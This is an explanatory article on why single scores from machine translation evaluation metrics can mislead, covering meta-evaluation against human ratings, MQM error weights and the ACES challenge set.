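# Why a single overall score from one evaluation metric can mislead

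## What is an evaluation metric, and how is a metric itself tested?

An evaluation metric is an automatic procedure that gives a generated text a quality score. Researchers use metrics to compare machine translation systems, to check whether a change has improved a system, and often to rank many competing systems by a single number. Machine translation has an unusually long record of testing its metrics. Since 2008, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared metrics' scores with human judgements of the same translations. Much of the evidence on what a single score leaves out comes from these comparisons.

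*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what a metric has to do with an example in which a system translates the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") as "I don't speak Spanish!" The English is faultless, so a reader who doesn't know Italian would not suspect an error. The paper shows a score of 25 per cent for this translation. Other scores would also be reasonable, because the score depends on what the translation is for. It would be useless to a hotel clerk, who might well respond by switching to Italian, which the guests don't speak. A proofreader, who would only have to change two words and a punctuation mark, might give it half marks.

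The sentence also has more than one right translation. "We do not speak Italian" and "None of us speaks Italian" would both be correct. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) say in *Experts, Errors, and Context* that translation is hard to evaluate mainly because any one input has many correct answers, and usually nobody has a list of them. A translation test therefore needs a reader who knows both languages, whereas an arithmetic test can be marked from an answer key.

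Human evaluation is slow. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators rated ten sets of English-to-Japanese translations. When they judged one output at a time, each paragraph took 77.8 seconds on average. Each set had 97 paragraphs, so rating all ten sets once takes about 21 hours of skilled work for one language pair. WMT covered 16 pairs in 2025, with around 20 systems in each. A research group that trains a new version of its system every few days cannot afford that much human rating each time. A metric can score the same 970 paragraphs in minutes. Speed and low price are strong reasons to use automatic scores, and they are the main ones.

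### The families of metric

The oldest metrics still in common use measure how much a system's output overlaps with a reference, which is normally a human translation of the same source. BLEU counts the word sequences they share and penalizes outputs that are too short. chrF does much the same with sequences of characters, so "speaks" partly matches "speak". Neither metric represents meaning. If the reference is "We don't speak Italian", the mistranslation "I don't speak Spanish" shares two of its four words and one of its three two-word sequences with the reference, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The correct translation "None of us speaks Italian" shares only one of its five words and no two-word sequences. Such accidents partly cancel out over a test set of hundreds of sentences, which helps explain why overlap metrics work as well as they do.

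BERTScore and YiSi-1 compare words by similarity instead of requiring exact matches, so a synonym doesn't count as a miss. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context, and words with similar uses tend to get similar lists. BERTScore pairs the words of the output with the words of the reference by how close their embeddings are. It then computes how much of the output has a counterpart in the reference (precision) and how much of the reference has a counterpart in the output (recall), and combines the two into one score.

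COMET and MetricX are trained metrics. Their developers start from a language model and train it further on translations that people have scored, until its predictions come close to the human scores. The model learns to score translations from these examples, without a written rule for what makes a translation good. COMET-22, the version that WMT uses as a baseline, predicts a score from embeddings of the source, the output and the reference, and its training data include the ratings that WMT collected from 2017 to 2019.

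A reference-free metric, also called a quality estimation system, compares the output directly with the source, without a human translation as a reference. CometKiwi is the reference-free counterpart of COMET, and MetricX also has a reference-free version. These metrics let a company score live translations that have no reference, and they don't penalize a correct translation for differing from one particular translator's version.

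An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare texts. It may need no training on human ratings. For example, GEMBA-v2, an entry in the 2025 WMT comparison, prompts a general-purpose GPT model. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) describes a more elaborate judge, TransRubric, which receives the source, the translation, the instructions given to the translator and, if there is one, a reference. It lists each fault with a severity and a type, such as accuracy, completeness or terminology, before giving a score from 0 to 100. The team runs two different language models as judges and averages their scores. An LLM judge that works without a reference is also a reference-free metric, so the families overlap somewhat.

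### The human yardsticks

All of these numbers need to be checked against human judgments, which can be collected in several ways. Freitag and colleagues trace formal human evaluation back to the ALPAC report of 1966, in which readers judged separately how intelligible and how faithful a translation was. WMT's first campaign, in 2006, kept that division and used five-point ratings for accuracy and for fluency. WMT later switched to ranking outputs against one another. From 2017 its official method was direct rating (called direct assessment in the literature), in which people give each translation one score on a continuous scale up to 100, with the emphasis on meaning. Direct ratings are quick to collect, but they don't record why a translation scored, say, 25.

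In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), expert annotators mark every error in the text and label it with a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. The score is then calculated from these errors. In the instructions for its error-marking task, WMT (2026) defines a minor error as an imperfection that doesn't affect the core message, such as an awkward phrase, and a major error as one that confuses the meaning or misrepresents the source.

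The usual penalties come from Freitag and colleagues:

| Error | Penalty points |
|---|---|
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Passage too garbled to annotate ("non-translation") | 25 |

A perfect passage scores 0. Annotators mark at most five errors in a passage, so the worst possible total is also 25. Punctuation errors have a low weight because mistakes such as a misplaced space or the wrong style of quotation mark don't change the meaning, and software can easily correct them. But a missing comma that changes the meaning, such as the one in "Let's eat, grandma", is a major error and counts for the full 5 points.

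Freitag and colleagues chose the penalty of 5 for a major error by fixing the minor penalty at 1, trying major penalties from 1 to 10, and checking how stable the ranking of systems stayed under resampling. A penalty of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling the systems apart. It therefore suits ranking systems, but it doesn't measure how much a major error harms a reader.

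An annotator could mark three errors in the translation "I don't speak Spanish!" Two are major accuracy errors, worth 5 points each, because the source has "we" instead of "I" and "Italian" instead of "Spanish". The third is a minor punctuation error, worth 0.1 points, because an exclamation mark replaces a full stop. The total is 10.1. Another annotator following the same rules might call "I" for "we" a minor error, worth 1 point, since one guest may speak for the party. The total would then be 6.1.

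Different weights would give different scores. For its 2026 evaluation, WMT converts lists of marked errors into scores out of 100 by subtracting 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. Under this rule, the same three errors (two major, one minor) give a score of 77.5, whereas the 2025 organisers used 25 as the example score for that translation. The 2026 rule is meant for paragraphs, where errors can accumulate, and it deducts far too little for errors in a four-word sentence.

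Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a compromise between direct rating and MQM. The annotator marks the errors and their severity, but not their categories, then scores the translation from 0 to 100 on a slider. The 2025 guidance labelled 0 "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". Marking the errors first makes the annotator look closely, but the score is still a judgement. In 2025, WMT used ESA for 14 of its 16 language pairs and MQM for the other two. For 2026, it chose contrastive ESA (WMT, 2026), a protocol by Zouhar and colleagues that shows three systems' outputs on the screen together. In their trial, this reduced the time per paragraph from 77.8 seconds to 53.7 and the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation from 20 points to 17.

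Seventeen points out of 100 is still a wide gap, and it isn't unique to that trial. The Tencent team had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English, and the ten scores for a single translation had a standard deviation of 15.6 points on average. Translation experts then revised the scores to produce an agreed standard. Given two translations of the same text, the average annotator picked the one that ranked higher under that standard only 54.7 per cent of the time. So when a metric's score for a passage differs from one person's score, the metric's score may be the right one.

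Averaging over many passages removes much of this noise, but not the differences caused by the rating protocol. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-annotate output from WMT's 2020 competition with MQM. The ten English-to-German entries included three human translations, which ranked first, second and third under MQM. One of the three had ranked last in WMT's own human ratings, which used a 0 to 100 scale. Most of the automatic metrics in the study agreed with the MQM ranking better than WMT's human ratings did. Before 2021, a developer could therefore have marked a metric down for disagreeing with WMT's raters even though it agreed with the professional translators better than those raters did.

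### How a metric is tested

Testing a metric is called meta-evaluation, and it usually means measuring how well the metric's scores agree with human scores, at either the segment level or the system level. At the segment level, a tester compares translations of the same passage and checks whether the metric gives the higher score to the one that people prefer. A segment used to be a single sentence, but since 2025 WMT's segments have each contained several. At the system level, the tester averages each system's scores over the whole test set and checks whether the metric's averages rank the systems in the same order as the human averages. Segment-level agreement matters to a publisher who wants to hold back individual bad translations, while system-level agreement matters to a buyer choosing between two translation engines.

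A statistic that expresses the agreement is a meta-metric. For a long time the standard choice was a correlation coefficient. Pairwise accuracy, which has become common since 2021, is easier to read: it is the share of pairs that the metric puts in the right order. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, write it as

PA = (1 / |P|) × Σ 1[ sgn(mⱼ − mᵢ) = sgn(hⱼ − hᵢ) ]

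where the sum runs over every pair of systems i and j in the set P, and |P| is the number of pairs. The letters m and h stand for the metric's score and the human score. The function sgn keeps only the sign of a difference, and the square bracket counts 1 if the two signs match and 0 if they do not. Pairs on which the human scores tie stay out of the set. With MQM, where a lower total is better, one reverses the sign of the human scores first.

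Suppose four systems, A, B, C and D, have average human scores of 84, 81, 76 and 70, and a metric gives them 88, 90, 85 and 79. Four systems make 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs.

| Pair | Human difference | Metric difference | Same sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | +3 | −2 | no |
| A − C | +8 | +3 | yes |
| A − D | +14 | +9 | yes |
| B − C | +5 | +5 | yes |
| B − D | +11 | +11 | yes |
| C − D | +6 | +6 | yes |

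The signs agree for five of the six pairs, so the pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would get about half the pairs right. The metric misorders only the top two systems, so anyone who used it to pick the best system would pick the wrong one. The formula gives that pair the same weight as any other. It also ignores the size of the differences, which is one reason WMT now uses soft pairwise accuracy, a variant that accounts for how statistically certain each preference is. At the segment level, a metric often gives two translations the same score, and a procedure called tie calibration handles those cases.

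The figures for real metrics look respectable. The Tencent team reprints a selection of the official results from WMT's 2026 comparison, averaged over eight language pairs. The segment-level column shows a correlation called Pairwise Difference Pearson, which *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) introduced. It measures how well the metric agrees with human raters on the differences between translations of the same segment. The system-level column shows soft pairwise accuracy. In both columns, 1 means perfect agreement.

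| Metric | Family | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge, without reference | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| COMET-22 | Trained, with reference | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| BERTScore | Embedding similarity | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Trained, reference-free | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The LLM judge leads in both columns. But at the system level, chrF, which only compares strings of characters, comes within 0.034 of the judge and ahead of COMET-22 and BERTScore. The references may have contributed to this result. Professional translators wrote the 2025 references from scratch, whereas the 2026 references were machine translations that people had corrected or an automatic process had selected. Even so, a metric that doesn't take meaning into account can rank translation systems much as people do.

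Suppose that the human raters took nine points off each of the invented systems B, C and D for wrong names, and four points off A, and that the metric does not register wrong names at all. Adding those points back to the human scores gives 88, 90, 85 and 79, which are exactly the metric's scores. The metric has missed every wrong name, yet it still gets five of the six pairs right. If A also lost nine points to wrong names but kept its human score of 84 by doing better elsewhere, the metric would give it 93, all six signs would agree, and the pairwise accuracy would be a perfect 1.

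A metric that misses one kind of error will generally rank two systems in the wrong order only when the system that makes more of those errors is better in other respects, but not by enough to make up for them. Systems of a similar kind often make a given error at similar rates, and good systems tend to be better than bad ones at most things. When both of these hold, a metric can track general quality and get a high agreement score even if it never penalizes a wrong name, a wrong number or "Spanish" in place of "Italian".

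High average agreement with human judges does not show that a metric detects every kind of error. To find out which errors a metric detects, researchers use challenge sets, in which each item probes one known kind of error. Lavie and colleagues report that the 2025 challenge sets still exposed major weaknesses in current metrics, including susceptibility to fluent text unrelated to the source.

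## What is lost when different errors are added into one number?

Even a metric that detected every error would still have to add errors of different kinds into one number. A wrong name, a missing sentence and a clumsy phrase have no common unit, so the metric needs weights that set how many clumsy phrases count as much as one wrong name. The right weights can't be determined from the text alone, because they depend on how much each error matters to the person using the translation. The same error can matter a great deal to one person and not at all to another. If two systems make different mixes of errors, the better system for one person may be the worse one for another, in which case no single ranking is right for both.

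The argument also applies to scores that have no visible weights. Freitag and colleagues point out that any scoring or ranking of translations implicitly depends on finding errors in them. A rater who sets an ESA slider to 66 has decided how much the errors matter but hasn't recorded that decision. The relative weight COMET gives to different errors comes from its raters and its training, and nobody can look it up.

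### Two worked examples

Suppose two systems translate a medicine leaflet. The first writes "50 mg" where the source has "5 mg" and makes no other mistake. The second gets the dose right but has five awkward phrases. Under the usual MQM penalties, both translations get 5 penalty points, the first for one major error and the second for five minor ones. But a patient who follows the first leaflet takes ten times the right dose. A publisher whose pharmacist checks every figure before printing might still prefer the first leaflet, since correcting one number takes less time than rewriting five phrases.

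Some schemes add a "critical" level for errors like the wrong dose. *LQM* (2026), an error-marking scheme for machine translation, counts a critical error as 25 minor ones. *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024), from the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, uses multipliers of 50 for a minor error, 150 for a major one and 1,500 for a critical one, so a critical error equals 30 minor ones. Under these schemes, the dangerous leaflet would score the same as one with 25 or 30 awkward phrases. These ratios are better, but a patient would presumably not accept the wrong dose in return for any number of stylistic improvements. Freitag and colleagues left a critical level out of their scheme because its definition often depends on the context.

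In the second example, system P makes 10 major and 10 minor errors on a test set, and system Q makes 6 major and 35 minor ones. If a minor error costs 1 point and a major error costs w points, the totals are

P = 10w + 10 and Q = 6w + 35.

Q makes four fewer major errors than P and 25 more minor ones, so the two systems tie when four major errors count as much as 25 minor ones, at w = 25/4 = 6.25. P has the lower total below that value, and Q does above it. Organisations use values on both sides of 6.25. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (Kayano and Sugawara, 2025) reports that the Japan Translation Federation's guidelines give 1 point for a minor error, 10 for a major one and 100 for a critical one.

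| Cost of a major error, in minor errors | P | Q | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (European Parliament) | 40 | 53 | P |
| 4 (WMT's 2026 rule) | 50 | 59 | P |
| 5 (usual MQM penalties) | 60 | 65 | P |
| 10 (Japan Translation Federation) | 110 | 95 | Q |

These organisations don't define "major" in quite the same way, so in practice their annotators might also count different numbers of major errors.

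Real comparisons can be just as close. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, compared five commercial interpreting systems with 26 human interpreters (professionals and advanced students) on simultaneous interpreting from English into Chinese. Ding counted one major error as five minor ones, after asking ten practising interpreters how many minor errors do as much harm as a major one. On one half of a prepared speech, the strongest system made 5 major and 10 minor errors, while one of the interpreters made 4 major and 16 minor ones. If a major error counts as five minor ones, the system does better, with 35 penalty points to the interpreter's 36. If it counts as six, they tie, and if it counts as ten, the interpreter does better, with 56 points to the system's 60. On the same text, the system beat 22 of the 26 interpreters when a major error counted as three minor ones,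 21 when it counted as five, 18 when it counted as ten, and 15 when only major errors counted.

The system and the interpreter also made different kinds of error. Four of the system's five major errors distorted the meaning, and it left out no minor details. Two of the interpreter's four major errors were omissions, as were nine of the minor ones. Omissions leave a listener with less information, but a listener may believe a distorted claim and act on it. This difference is lost when errors are weighted only by severity.

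Weights for particular kinds of error can also change a ranking. In the English-to-German evaluation by Freitag and colleagues, the best machine system, Tohoku-AIP-NTT, had 2.02 penalty points per segment, against 2.25 for OPPO and 2.33 for eTranslation. But Tohoku made many more punctuation errors, which contributed 0.067 points to its total, compared with 0.013 for OPPO and 0.011 for eTranslation. Nearly all punctuation errors in the study were minor and counted for only 0.1 points each. If they had counted for 1 point each, like other minor errors, the totals would have been roughly 2.6, 2.4 and 2.4, and Tohoku would have ranked last of the three. The low penalty suits a publisher who corrects the output first better than someone who sends it to customers uncorrected.

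### When the weights make no difference

A single score does no harm to the ranking if one system is at least as good as the other on every kind of error. Let A make aₖ errors of kind k and B make bₖ, and let wₖ be the weight of that kind, which may be any number from zero upwards. If aₖ ≤ bₖ for every k, then

Σ wₖaₖ ≤ Σ wₖbₖ

whatever the weights are. Economists and decision theorists call this dominance. Users may then disagree about how much better A is, but none of them has a reason to prefer B.

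One of the human translations in the English-to-German evaluation had the fewest penalty points of all ten entries for major errors, minor errors, accuracy and fluency, so it comes first however one weighs major errors against minor ones, or accuracy against fluency. An entry is less likely to have the fewest points in every category when the categories are finer. The two ordinary human translations together averaged about a third of the machine systems' penalty points, yet they had more than twice as many points for adding content that the source doesn't contain, so a user who minded only additions would have preferred the machine translations. Freitag and colleagues suggest that human translators add words to make a text read better.

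Even without dominance, the weights may matter little. When Freitag and colleagues ranked the ten entries by major errors alone, only two neighbouring systems changed places compared with the full score, and the same happened in Chinese-to-English. Ding's main result also held under every weighting. Depending on the weights, the strongest system beat 15 to 22 of the 26 interpreters on the prepared speech, but only 3 to 6 on an unscripted interview. Reasonable changes of weight mostly reorder systems with similar scores. Rankings can still differ considerably, because good systems often have similar scores. In the English-to-German evaluation, four of the seven machine systems were within 0.15 points of one another.

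A single score is also harmless to the ranking if everyone concerned accepts its weights. A company that translates only repair manuals for one group of mechanics may be able to agree on how serious a wrong part number is compared with a clumsy sentence. The readers of a public ranking have many purposes and have had no chance to agree on weights.

### What an error costs in use

Transius, a centre for legal and institutional translation studies at the University of Geneva, tells its assessors that an error's penalty may vary with the context and purpose of the text. Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* by feeding translations into programs that used them to perform a task. They asked whether a metric's score for a single translation predicts the program's success, and which errors make the program fail.

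The study used three tasks. In the first, a program turns a question about flights into a database query. In the second, a program finds the answer to a question in a paragraph of text. In the third, called dialogue state tracking, a program records what a customer wants, such as a type of food or a booking time. All three programs work in English, so requests in other languages must first be machine-translated. One customer asks in Chinese whether Cambridge has any good Jamaican food, and the translation is "Does Cambridge have a good meal in Jamaica?" A program using this translation would look for restaurants in Jamaica.

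The researchers kept only the test items that the program handled correctly in the original English, so if it failed on the translated version, the translation was the likely cause. They scored the translations with nine metrics and used separate data to choose a cut-off for each metric, which turned its scores into labels of "good" or "bad". They then compared the labels with the programs' successes and failures using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing. The table shows five of the nine metrics. COMET-DA is an earlier member of the COMET family, and UniTE is another trained metric.

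| Metric | Flight queries | Question answering | Dialogue tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.179 | 0.121 | 0.082 |
| chrF | 0.234 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| BERTScore | 0.205 | 0.127 | 0.071 |
| COMET-DA | 0.228 | 0.137 | 0.244 |
| UniTE | 0.225 | 0.012 | 0.262 |

Across all nine metrics, the correlations ranged from 0.012 to 0.262, and Moghe and colleagues class anything below 0.3 as negligible. The best metric also differed for each task. UniTE was the best for dialogue tracking and the worst for question answering.

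The researchers then examined 100 cases for each task where COMET-DA's rating didn't match the program's result, and identified the translation errors. Errors of fluency did little harm to flight queries or dialogue tracking, but an ungrammatical question often led the question-answering program to a wrong answer. That program could often still find the answer when a name inside it was mistranslated, because it located the answer from the words around it. In dialogue tracking, however, writing "Lester" instead of "Leicester" put the wrong place in the customer's request. Omissions often didn't matter in dialogue tracking, where the missing words tended to be pleasantries. But one flight request lost "United Airlines", a crucial detail, in translation, and COMET-DA still scored it well above the cut-off.

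Many of the low correlations reflect plain mistakes by the metrics, so they are weaker evidence for the weighting argument than these error patterns are. About half of the translations that COMET-DA rejected although the program succeeded contained no error in the first two tasks, and 73 per cent contained none in dialogue tracking. Many were correct paraphrases of the reference. The metrics also date from 2022 or earlier, and none is an LLM judge. A better metric would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but it would still have to give one score to a translation with bad grammar and correct names, even though such a translation suits the flight program and not the question-answering one. The error analysis covers only one language per task, so the details may differ in other languages.

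With human users, it is harder to find out how much harm an error does, partly because they can't see all the errors. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) cites earlier evidence that fluency errors affect people's reported trust in machine translation more than accuracy errors do. This is understandable, since a patient who can't read the source can't tell that "50 mg" should be "5 mg". Weights based on readers' complaints could therefore be a poor guide to how much harm each type of error does.

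### Choosing weights and inheriting them

Decisions still need a single ranking of the options. A hospital buying a translation system has to choose one, and if no candidate is best at everything, it must trade some errors against others. It may well use a weighted score to do this, but it can choose the weights for its own purpose and write down its reasons, so that a doctor who disagrees can ask for different ones. If it simply takes the winner of a public ranking, it also accepts a set of weights, perhaps without knowing what they are.

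Researchers often inherit weights as well. *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), a paper on translating classical languages, tells its LLM judge to "use the standard weights" of 25, 5 and 1 for critical, major and minor errors. *LQM* uses the same three numbers and gives every type of error equal weight. Researchers who test alternatives may be looking for a stable ranking, as Freitag and colleagues were, and not for the harm to a user. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compares four sets of weights on repeated random samples and keeps the set whose rankings agree best across samples, but a stable score can still rank systems in the wrong order for a particular user, such as a hospital.

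Kayano and Sugawara set their weights to suit texts meant to appeal to investors. They compared five English versions of the corporate philosophies of 33 Japanese companies, giving style errors a weight of 1.5, errors of grammar and other linguistic conventions 0.8, and accuracy errors only 0.7. Such a low weight for accuracy would be reckless for a medicine leaflet, but the researchers had checked that none of the versions contained serious accuracy errors, and the texts included no financial figures. For a revenue forecast, they suggest in their guide a weight of 1.0 for accuracy, 0.5 for style and 1.5 for local conventions such as the currency.

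Eighteen English-speaking readers, most with degrees in fields such as accounting or finance, also ranked the five versions by overall appeal. Their favourite on average was a Google translation that ChatGPT had revised with the purpose and audience in its instructions. The two experts who marked the errors also gave this version the best weighted score. CometKiwi gave its highest average score to the unrevised Google translation, which had the worst average rank among the readers, although its gap to the companies' own translations was too small to be statistically significant.

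## Which kinds of error do the different metrics notice?

Anyone can run an experiment to find out how much a wrong name lowers a COMET score, which can't be looked up. The tester changes a name in a translation and checks whether the score falls. A contrastive challenge set is a large collection of such experiments, with separate results for wrong names, missing phrases, untranslated words and other errors.

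### How a contrastive challenge set works

Each item has a source sentence, a reference and two translations. One translation contains the error under test, and the other is right on that point. The good translation may have other flaws, but it must be better than the incorrect one. The metric scores the two separately, with no indication of which is which, and passes the item if the good translation gets the higher score. Because every item includes both a source and a reference, the same set can test metrics that use references and metrics that don't.

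One item in the ACES challenge set uses the German sentence "Der Manager feuerte die Bäckerin". The ending "-in" shows that the baker is a woman, but the English reference, "The manager fired the baker", leaves this out. The correct translation has "the female baker" and the incorrect one has "the male baker". Both are equally close to the reference, so a metric can reliably score the correct one higher only if it uses the source.

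Testers usually report the results for each kind of error as a figure between −1 and 1:

τ = (passes − failures) / (passes + failures)

Researchers call this a "Kendall's tau-like" correlation, after an older statistic for comparing rankings. The share of items passed is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.5 means the metric passed 75 per cent of the items, and a τ of 0 means it passed half.

Ties count as failures, presumably because a metric that gives both translations the same score hasn't detected the error. This rule penalizes metrics that use only a few different scores. Suppose a metric scores the good translation higher in 40 items out of 100, the incorrect one higher in 20, and both equally in the other 40. When the scores differ, the metric is right twice as often as it is wrong, but its τ is (40 − 60)/100 = −0.2, which is below the 0 expected from tossing a coin.

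### How the ACES items were made

Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025) describe the ACES challenge set in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* and use it to test 47 metrics from WMT's 2022 and 2023 comparisons. ACES has 36,476 items covering 68 phenomena and 146 language pairs. The phenomena fall into nine categories of accuracy error and one of punctuation error.

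Programs made most of the items from existing collections of sentences, many from Wikipedia. For dates, the good translation shortens "November" to "Nov." and the incorrect one has "August". For units, "100 feet" becomes "30.5 metres" in the good translation, and either "100 metres" or "30.5 feet" in the incorrect one. People wrote or edited other items by hand, such as one where "apple pie and fried chicken" becomes "chicken pie and fried apple". A smaller group uses real mistakes that the researchers found in machine translations.

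Overtranslation means using a word that is more specific than the source, such as "BMW" for "car", and undertranslation means using one that is too general, such as "vehicle". "Do not translate" errors occur when a system translates something it should have left alone, such as a song title. In the "wrong language" items, the incorrect translation is a good translation into a related language, such as Catalan when the user asked for Spanish. The real-world knowledge items require some reasoning. For example, when the German source means "A man was murdered", the good translation is "A man died", which follows from the source, and the incorrect one is "A man was attacked", which doesn't, since he might have been poisoned.

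The same error can be easy or hard to detect, depending on the good translation it is paired with. ACES tests errors in names and numbers at three levels of difficulty. In one example, the reference is "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album." At the easiest level, the good translation only moves "however" to the front, and the incorrect one is identical except that "Garza" replaces "Madonna". At the hardest level, the incorrect translation is the reference with "Garza" in place of "Madonna", while the good one is worded quite differently: "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though."

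An overlap metric ranks the first pair correctly, because the two translations differ by one word and only the good one has the word that matches the reference. In the hardest pair, the incorrect translation shares ten of its eleven words and eight of its ten two-word sequences with the reference, while the good one shares only six words and two sequences. BLEU will therefore give the sentence with the wrong musician a higher score. When a metric has a low pass rate in ACES, the errors often did lower its scores, but by too little to outweigh a difference in wording.

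The results are also limited because many phenomena cover only a few of the set's 146 language pairs. The items on overtranslation all go into English from six languages, and those on punctuation are all English to German. In addition, people did not check every automatic item, and some are debatable. In an example of undertranslation that Moghe and colleagues print, the version marked incorrect changes "son" to "male offspring". This is clumsy but means the same thing, so a metric that "fails" the item has arguably missed a fault of style, not accuracy.

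### Results by kind of error

The table shows τ for five of the metrics that WMT tested in 2022, and the average for the 24 that covered every language pair. MetricX here is metricx_xl_DA_2019, an early version trained on direct ratings. KG-BERTScore is a reference-free metric from Huawei that uses a multilingual knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them.

| Error type | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET-22 | MetricX | KG-BERTScore | All 24 |
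|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.748 | 0.880 | 0.333 | 0.395 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Omission | 0.435 | 0.750 | 0.806 | 0.852 | 0.812 | 0.713 |
| Mistranslation | −0.229 | 0.320 | 0.566 | 0.545 | 0.489 | 0.389 |
| Overtranslation | −0.838 | −0.110 | 0.690 | 0.692 | 0.654 | 0.312 |
| Undertranslation | −0.856 | −0.190 | 0.538 | 0.376 | 0.528 | 0.167 |
| Untranslated | 0.353 | 0.767 | 0.536 | 0.722 | −0.456 | 0.404 |
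| Do not translate | 0.600 | 0.960 | 0.900 | 0.940 | 0.760 | 0.735 |
| Real-world knowledge | −0.768 | 0.031 | 0.574 | 0.740 | 0.487 | 0.282 |
| Wrong language | 0.661 | 0.563 | −0.318 | 0.521 | 0.306 | 0.075 |
| Punctuation | 0.638 | 0.849 | 0.539 | 0.670 | 0.255 | 0.578 |

BLEU does better than COMET-22 on two serious kinds of error. It passes 87 per cent of the addition items and 83 per cent of the wrong-language items, compared with 67 and 34 per cent for COMET-22. On overtranslation, however, COMET-22 passes 85 per cent of the items and BLEU passes 8 per cent. A developer whose system sometimes invents phrases or switches into a neighbouring language might learn more about those faults from BLEU, although COMET-22 does better on most other kinds of error.

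BLEU's 8 per cent partly reflects how the items were made. The program made each incorrect translation by changing one noun in the reference, while the good translation is a paraphrase, as in the hardest items on names. Two competing systems would seldom produce such a pair, because neither has the reference. The result shows that BLEU can't tell a bad near-copy from a good paraphrase, but it probably exaggerates how often BLEU would misjudge an overtranslation in practice.

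The same feature of the set favors reference-free metrics. Moghe and colleagues explain that these metrics did about as well as those with references because many ACES items make the reference useless, as with the baker, or misleading, as with Madonna. CometKiwi had the third-highest overall ACES result in 2022, but its 2022 version came last of the five metrics listed earlier from WMT's 2026 comparison with human raters. The two results are compatible because ACES has far more items with useless or misleading references than an ordinary test set does.

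COMET-QE, an older reference-free metric, did badly on additions by any reading, with a τ of −0.538. In 77 per cent of these items, it scored the version with an invented phrase at least as high as the version without one. One such item adds "of child-friendly options" to a sentence about the selection in a district of Charlotte, North Carolina.

Seven metrics had the best or joint best result in at least one of the ten categories. chrF led on untranslated text and wrong language, BERTScore on additions and punctuation, and CometKiwi on mistranslation, while three versions of MetricX between them led on overtranslation, undertranslation and real-world knowledge. KG-BERTScore, which had the best overall score that year, led in none. *BLEU Meets COMET* (2023), in which a separate team ran its own metrics on ACES, also found that the best metric varied widely by category. In that study, chrF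 did especially well on text wholly or partly in the wrong language and on punctuation.

The category scores are averages too, and they can hide differences of the same kind. Mistranslation accounts for 24,457 of the 36,476 items, and Moghe and colleagues divide it into errors in pronouns and linking words, "hallucination" (wrong names, numbers, dates and units, as well as nonsense words), and everything else. On the hallucination items, another version of MetricX, metricx_xxl_MQM_2020, had a τ of 0.713, against 0.493 for CometKiwi. On the "everything else" items, CometKiwi had 0.637 and MetricX 0.392. Someone who read only the combined mistranslation figures, 0.631 for CometKiwi and 0.578 for MetricX, would choose CometKiwi even for translating price lists, for example, where wrong numbers do the most damage.

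The 2023 results have no clear winner either, but they can't be compared with those from 2022. About 7 per cent of the items gave different results in the two years even for metrics that hadn't changed, perhaps because WMT handled double quotation marks differently. The overall score listed for COMET-22 was 16.4 in 2022 and 13.5 in 2023.

### A single score for the metrics themselves

That overall score is the ACES-Score. It combines the ten results with weights taken from the usual MQM penalties for major, minor and punctuation errors:

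ACES-Score = 5 × (addition + omission + mistranslation + overtranslation + undertranslation) + 1 × (untranslated + do not translate + real-world knowledge + wrong language) + 0.1 × punctuation

Each name stands for the metric's τ in that category, so the score can range from −29.1 to 29.1. Moghe and colleagues gave untranslated text, "do not translate" errors and wrong language a low weight because language-detection software or a human editor can easily catch them. They gave real-world knowledge a low weight because they didn't expect metrics to have any and didn't want to penalize them for lacking it. The weights therefore reflect both how much an error matters and how much one can fairly expect of a metric.

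KG-BERTScore came first in 2022 with 17.5, just ahead of MetricX with 17.2. The next table shows the totals recalculated from the category results above. MetricX's recalculated score is 17.29, slightly higher than the published figure, but the order is the same.

| | KG-BERTScore | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the five categories with weight 5 | 3.273 | 2.860 |
| Sum of the four categories with weight 1 | 1.097 | 2.923 |
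| Punctuation, with weight 0.1 | 0.255 | 0.670 |
| ACES-Score | 17.49 | 17.29 |
| Nine accuracy categories weighted equally | 4.37 | 5.78 |

MetricX wins comfortably when the nine accuracy categories have equal weights. KG-BERTScore comes first only because the heavy categories count 5 times as much as the light ones. It leads by 0.413 in the heavy categories and trails by 1.826 in the light ones, so multiplying its lead by 5 puts it ahead. The two metrics tie at a ratio of about 4.5. At a ratio of 4, as in WMT's 2026 rule, MetricX would come first, by 14.4 to 14.2. The choice between two metrics can therefore depend on a weight, just as the choice between two translation systems can.

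Moghe and colleagues advise readers not to draw conclusions from the ACES-Score alone. In their example from 2023, chrF had a τ above 0.6 in six of the ten categories, while XCOMET-XL, a trained metric that also marks errors, did so in only two. Yet chrF's ACES-Score was 3.7 and XCOMET-XL's was 13.3. They also warn that developers could raise the score by concentrating on the categories with high weights. They still consider the score useful as a quick check on whether a change to one metric has improved or worsened it, before a closer look at the categories.

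### How much an error costs

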